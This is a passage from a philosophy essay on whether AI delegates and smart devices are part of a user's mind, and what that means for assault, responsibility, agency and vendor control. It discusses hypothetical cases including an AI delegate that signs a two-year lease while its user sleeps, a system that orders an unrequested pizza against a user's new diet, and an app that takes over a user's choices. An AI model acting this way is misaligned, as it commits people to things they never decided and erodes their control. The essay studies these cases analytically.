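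The integration that Carter and Palermos require is the continuous two-way interaction that Palermos had already made the test of extended cognition, and this test has some odd results. They ask readers whether having their appointments, contacts and notes scrambled would feel like damage to property or like an assault. Yet by their test, phone numbers stored on a card are not part of anyone's mind. In Maya's case, the test implies that sabotaging the delegate while she was writing her letter would be assault, but that erasing its record of everything she had promised in three years would only be property damage, even though the erasure would probably hurt her more.

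Palermos's later work may cover the record too. According to Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, Palermos now argues that Otto's whole process of storing and retrieving information extends into his notebook, even if its entries are not beliefs. Capriati doubts that people would accept the legal consequences, and asks whether tampering with someone's device should count the same as manipulating their mind through torture. The comparison is a little unfair, because assault also includes minor acts such as a shove, and the law doesn't punish all assaults alike.

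Capriati also argues that thoughts and stored data have different kinds of value. Someone lost on a mountain at night might sooner give up her hazy memory of the path than the exact route on her phone, so the special value of thoughts can't be their usefulness. He suggests that thoughts have this value because they are hard to put exactly into words, whereas stored data are already in words or pictures. This may be true of a mood or a half-formed idea, but Maya's promise to repaint the hallway is just as easy to put into words when she keeps it in her head.

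In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera (2026) presents a dilemma for the idea of extended assault. Either the idea is only a matter of terminology, because anyone who calls a device part of a person will also call an attack on it an attack on her, or it relies on the mistaken assumption that the moral right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. Most novelists would rather be shoved in a queue, which is assault, than have the only copy of their manuscript burned, which is property damage. What matters to Maya is how much she loses and whether she can get it back.

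Ethical parity is the more general idea that changing a person's surroundings can matter as much morally as changing her brain. Levy (2011) argues that people have relied on symbols and other outside support for so long that mental life is at least deeply embedded in the world. He concludes that this removes the moral distinction between internal and external interventions. A critic of extended cognition could accept this argument, because it requires only that the mind depend on its surroundings.

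Parity could also lead people to protect the brain less. If altering Maya's files is on a par with altering her brain, the files may deserve more protection, but it may also be that some changes to her brain are no worse than reorganising her files. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) argues that, on an extended account of the mind, neurotechnologies might no longer pose a uniquely serious threat to the right to mental integrity, and the right might even protect some of them as parts of the mind.

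### Choosing a theory for its moral results

Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza think the distinction between embedded and extended cognition may matter more to ethics than to metaphysics. *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (Cassinadri and Fasoli, 2023) reports that Farina and Lavazza regard the metaphysical debate as a stalemate and propose to let moral preferences decide it. Farina and Lavazza prefer the extended view because it describes people as actively incorporating their tools and becoming smarter, rather than as losing abilities to those tools.

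Caroline King makes a similar argument with the example of Dana, a student with a learning disability who uses a graphic organiser to plan and make decisions. King thinks it would be unfair to say that Dana can't do these things just because she needs the organiser. On the embedded view, the organiser's work is not Dana's, so King thinks this view gives her too little credit and contributes to her marginalisation. King concludes that we have a good moral reason to adopt the extended view.

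Cassinadri and Fasoli reply that the moral difference comes from extra assumptions, not from either view of the mind. King assumes that giving people less credit for mental work marginalises them. Cassinadri and Fasoli think this rests on a further assumption, that a person who depends on a tool is in a worse moral position than one who doesn't, and they consider that assumption prejudiced against disabled people. Without it, the embedded description of Dana is not insulting. She plans well with an organiser, as other people see well with glasses, and using the organiser well is itself a skill.

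A view's good moral consequences are also poor evidence that it is true. A patient would be better off if her tumour were harmless, but this gives her doctor no reason to think that it is. The method could also give different answers about the same delegate depending on whether Maya liked the lease it negotiated, which can't change what the delegate is. If the lease were excellent, it might flatter her to say that she had negotiated it herself, but if it were terrible, it would be kinder to say that she hadn't.

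### Concerns that remain on either view

Some writers think the choice between the two views changes little in ethics. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Clowes, Smart and Heersmink the claim that the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation do not change at all. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink make the weaker claim that some ethical concerns survive a change from one view to the other. They also think the choice can affect who is responsible for a decision.

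In one of their examples of a concern about autonomy, a person's AI system has learned to anticipate what she wants. She decides to go on a diet and stop ordering takeaways, but the system keeps showing her special offers and pictures of her favourite dishes, and then a pizza arrives that she did not order. The system acts on her old habits and so works against her new decision. This is a problem whether or not the system is part of her mind, because in either case she did not choose the pizza.

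In Clowes and colleagues' example about responsibility, Janet, a recruitment consultant, relies on an AI system to evaluate candidates, and the system turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. If the system is only a tool, they say, responsibility seems to fall on its developer, since the software influenced Janet in ways she could hardly see. If it is part of her cognitive system, her own thinking produced the biased decisions, and she seems responsible for them.

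But neither view settles how far a person is responsible. An employer who relies on a biased human adviser can be at fault for not checking the advice, although the adviser is not part of the employer. A woman whose undiagnosed brain tumour distorts her judgement may be blameless, although the distortion arises in her own brain. How far Janet is responsible depends on what warnings she had, whether she could have tested the system and how much choice she had about using it. The same questions apply to Maya, who knew that the delegate could sign agreements and gave it no limit on the length of the lease.

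### Six people and their devices

Telakivi and colleagues distinguish what makes up a person's agency from what makes up her cognition. Agency depends on cognition, but they think that to find out whether a device is part of an agent, we have to ask whether she is in control or being manipulated. They count someone as a moral agent if she can choose freely, can use moral reasons to work out what she ought to do, and is motivated and able to act on her conclusion. They then imagine six people, each with a device that affects one of these conditions.

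Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she cannot control her impulses well enough to choose freely. A smart shirt improves her impulse control enough for her to make her own decisions. Reko can already choose freely, but he wants help with his work schedule, his children's hobbies and his old friends. He gets an app that plans his day, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to drop a task. After a while, his choices come from the app instead of him.

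Riku wants to take other people's feelings into account, but he cannot recognise them and often fails to notice that he has upset someone. He gets a helmet that detects emotion in faces, movements and voices, and learns to use this information when he decides how to behave. Jari buys a device to improve his memory and at first enjoys recalling his past in detail. The device then starts giving him vivid images of events that never happened, and he bases his moral reasoning on them.

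Lisa knows what she ought to do and can plan it, but depression keeps her from starting. A pump monitors her mood and releases chemicals that strengthen her motivation when she tries to act. Telakivi and colleagues admit that motivation is harder to supply than the ability to recognise an emotion. Sari has always tried to do the right thing, but she is tired of the effort and buys a device to make hard moral decisions for her. For a time she behaves as well as before, but the device's prompts don't feel like her own reasons, and she loses the motivation to follow them.

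The shirt, the helmet and the pump give people a kind of agency they lacked, while the other three devices take agency away. All six are closely coupled to their users, so close coupling does not distinguish the helpful devices from the harmful ones. Reko's case is the most like Maya's, but his app does less than her delegate. It plans and prompts, but does not sign contracts for him while he sleeps.

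Telakivi and colleagues notice that it seems natural to call Mari and her shirt together a moral agent, but to say that Reko alone is the agent and his app is preventing him from acting as one. This difference is puzzling if both cases are simply a person joined to a device. They suggest justifying it by reasoning backwards. Once we have identified a moral agent, the capacities that make it one "belong to the agent", and so do the things that supply them. The shirt therefore counts as part of the agent, while the app is an outside influence.

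This may be a sensible way to decide what to call a part, but it can't support the agency-preservation claim. To argue that Maya keeps her agency because the delegate is part of her, someone would first have to show that the delegate supplies the capacities that make her an agent, since that is what being a part means on this proposal. The argument would therefore assume what it was meant to prove. Similarly, someone could define nourishing food as food that keeps people healthy, and then argue that a diet must be healthy because all its food is nourishing. Telakivi and colleagues do not use their proposal in this way.

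The proposal also implies that a part of an agent can never undermine her agency. Before Mari had the shirt, something in her brain produced impulses she could not control, yet few people would say it was outside her. The proposal would make Jari's device part of him while it worked but not when it invented a memory. A defender could avoid these results by following Cassinadri and Bianchini, who allow that an extension may leave its user worse off. The argument would then no longer be circular, but a delegate could be part of Maya and still reduce her agency.

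### Control without parthood, and parthood without control

We can test whether being part of a person matters to agency by separating it from control. Here, something is under Maya's control if it does what she has decided and she can change or stop it in time.

| | Under Maya's control | Not under Maya's control |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Maya | Her hand as she signs her name | Her hand as it trembles from nerves |
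| Not part of Maya | A courier taking her letter to the address she chose, whom she can still call back | A cousin who accepts a lease in her name without asking her |

A person can act through something that is not part of her. If a courier delivers Maya's letter telling her landlord that she is leaving, Maya has given notice, even though someone else put the letter through his door. Nor is every movement of a part of her body something she does as an agent. When her hand trembles, the movement is like a hiccup, because she does not decide to make it.

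The same test works for devices whose status is disputed. If a philosopher proved that Mari's shirt is not part of her, she would be as able to resist her impulses as before. If the philosopher then proved that Reko's app is part of him, his choices would still come from the app. Maya controlled the maximum rent but not the length of the lease, and a proof that the delegate is part of her would not change that.

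A defender can object that control is the wrong test for the things a person decides with. Inga does not supervise her memory, and nobody directs her own deliberation from outside it. If everything that contributed to a decision had to be controlled by something else, nobody could decide anything. So some things must count as Maya deciding even though she does not control them, and perhaps the delegate is one of them. The two-year term would then be her decision because the delegate was part of what made it.

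The objection is right that a person has to be made of something that does the controlling, but being part of what moves someone to act is not enough to make the act fully hers. A gambler's craving is part of his psychology, and when it drives him back to the casino, he may be acting against his own decision to stop. The demon that supplies Elsa's beliefs affects her deliberation as directly as anything could, but that doesn't make her any more in charge of her life. The lease would be Maya's decision only if the delegate's choice fit with what she wants and would stand by. A good human agent could meet that condition too, without being part of her.

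In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou describe a test of fit that does not require the assistant to be part of the user. If an AI assistant acts within its user's expectations, she should be able to recognise its actions as things she "would or could have done". "Could" makes the test too easy to pass, since Maya could have accepted almost any lease. "Would" is better, but an assistant can do what someone would have done without her having done it. If a mother orders her son's usual breakfast before he comes downstairs, he has not chosen it, even if she is right about what he would have chosen.

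Schiller and colleagues also worry about the steps that assistants remove. To find out when to leave for a meeting, a person now checks her calendar, finds the address in her email and plans the route on a map. An assistant could tell her when to go. This would save attention and remove distractions, but she would take part in fewer of the steps that organise her life. At each step, she might have noticed a mistake or changed her mind. Maya lost several such chances on the night she got the lease, because anyone bargaining in person would have had to think about the length of the lease before agreeing to it.

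### Treating a smart device as a tool

Telakivi and colleagues report that in 2019 Wheeler recommended stepping back from extended to embedded cognition in some risky cases involving AI. They ask whether to follow this advice for devices like Reko's app and Jari's memory enhancer. If the advice is to call a device a tool because it is dangerous, it has the same weakness as Farina and Lavazza's argument, since being dangerous does not put a device outside the person any more than it puts a tumour outside the patient's body.

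The advice makes more sense if it is about how to design and use such devices. Clowes and colleagues describe many apps as transparent in use, meaning that people can use them without paying attention to them, even though the apps reveal little about how they work or what biases they contain. Reko might have noticed sooner that the app was running his life if it had regularly shown him which of the day's decisions it had made. Maya's delegate could have asked her about the length of the lease before signing.

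If Maya follows the advice, she may also turn the delegate into just a tool. If she checks its answers as she would check a stranger's, it no longer meets the glue-and-trust conditions, so it would no longer be part of her mind. Checking would probably also give her more control over her affairs, in which case her agency would increase as the delegate became less a part of her.

However, if Riku had to question every reading from his helmet, he would lose much of its benefit, which is that he can use its information in the middle of a conversation. A person who checks everything may also have no time left for the decisions she most wants to make. The advice is most useful where an error would be serious and hard to undo, as it would be with a two-year lease but not with most of the phrases in Maya's letter.

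### Removing the delegate

If the delegate is part of Maya, that could still affect what other people may do to it. She depends on the company that provides it and on any government with power over that company. Suppose a government used export controls to force the company to withdraw the AI model that Maya's delegate runs on, then allowed the company to restore it three weeks later.

If the delegate was only a service, Maya lost access to a product for three weeks and might have a complaint against the company, but if it was part of her, the government disabled part of her mind. Even then, the withdrawal would not be an assault under Carter and Palermos's argument, which covers only intentional harm. But officials usually need a stronger reason to interfere with a person's body than to restrict the sale of a product, so the government might have owed her a warning or time to make other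 arrangements.

An embedded theorist could demand the same warning because of how much people depended on the model. A power company should not cut off the electricity to a patient's ventilator without notice, even though the power supply is not part of the patient. The duty comes from the harm that disconnection would do. So if Maya could easily manage without her delegate, she would have a weak claim to a warning, even if the delegate were part of her.

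The two views differ more clearly when the change does no harm. Suppose the company had moved Maya's records to another model overnight, and the new delegate worked just as well. She has little to complain about if the delegate is a service, but if it is part of her, the company has replaced part of her without asking. A surgeon who swapped a sleeping patient's healthy kidney for an equally good one would wrong the patient even if she never felt a difference. So if the delegate is part of Maya, she could have a claim against the company that dependence alone would not give her.

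A government department could also force a company to withdraw a model when neither the company nor the model's users wanted it to become unavailable. If a person's delegate relied on that model and was part of her agency, the department would control whether that part of her worked, and she would not. Regarding the delegate as part of her would not restore her access to it any sooner.

### Changing the delegate

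In a later work that Clowes and colleagues quote, Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo argue that because an AI extender becomes part of the user's mind, its manufacturer must not update it, discontinue it or access its data without the user's informed consent. On a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, they say, modifying an extender is like modifying a brain.

Clowes and colleagues show how difficult this rule would be to follow. They imagine a display that gives its wearer facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer finds a bug that sometimes produces wrong answers, and fixing it will change what the wearer believes. She would presumably want the fix, since she uses the display to get the facts right. But to ask for her consent, the manufacturer would have to know who she is, and her mental privacy might be safer if she were anonymous. In other cases, refusing an update would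 expose the user to hackers or stop the app from working.

Repairing the delegate also differs from changing whom it serves. An update that stops it from confusing two deadlines helps it do what Maya already wants, while one that makes it favour landlords who pay the company makes it work for someone else, even if every answer it gives her is accurate. She has a strong claim against the second update on either view, since even a lawyer, who is not part of her, would wrong her by secretly taking money from the other side. On the extended view, she may also have a claim to refuse the repair, as patients may refuse an operation that would help them.

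A harder example from Clowes and colleagues is an app that makes up for the loss of autobiographical memory in people with Alzheimer's disease. A few patients come to rely on a trial version. The company then redesigns the app to help millions and can no longer afford to maintain the trial version. Someone who considers only the total benefit might accept this, whereas someone who thinks people have a right to their own minds might forbid it. An embedded theorist can also object that the company encouraged vulnerable people to depend on the app and then abandoned them. But if the app was part of their memory, the company also took memories from people who could not rebuild them.

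Extra rights for parts of the mind would also be hard to apply. Palermos, in *Mind my extended mind*, argues that if the extended mind thesis is true, the information in closely integrated devices may count as mental data. Clowes and colleagues point out that a company that wanted to respect this status would first have to find out which data qualified. Under the glue-and-trust conditions, it would need to know how often each user consulted the data and how readily she believed them, so it would have to watch people closely to protect their privacy. A simpler rule would protect everyone's personal records, whether or not they belong to a mind.

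### Owning the delegate

In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) asks what it means to pay monthly rent for access to part of one's own mind, or to find advertisements in it. If people think partly with phones and software, a few technology firms own some of what people think with. Stronge proposes open standards, cooperative or public ownership, and AI agents that run on the user's own device under her control.

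The extended view makes vendor ownership seem more disturbing, because people do not normally accept that a company can own part of a living person. But an embedded theorist can raise most of the same concerns. A firm that supplies a town's only water has great power over the residents without owning any part of them, so governments regulate such firms or take them into public ownership. Public ownership of the model would not by itself give Maya more control, since a government can withdraw or change it just as a company can.

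It is also hard to say what each person could claim, because the same model may run the delegates of millions of people. If the model were part of each user's mind, and each user had a right to veto changes to her own mind, a single user could stop the company from changing the model. The claim is more plausible for what is specific to one person's delegate, such as Maya's records, her instructions and what the delegate has learned about her preferences. She could reasonably ask to keep these and take them to another company.

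A delegate that ran on Maya's own computer would protect her from a company changing its prices, policies or model. No one could withdraw it remotely or fill it with advertisements. But even if she owned all of it and called it part of her mind, it could still accept a two-year lease while she slept if she gave it the same instructions.
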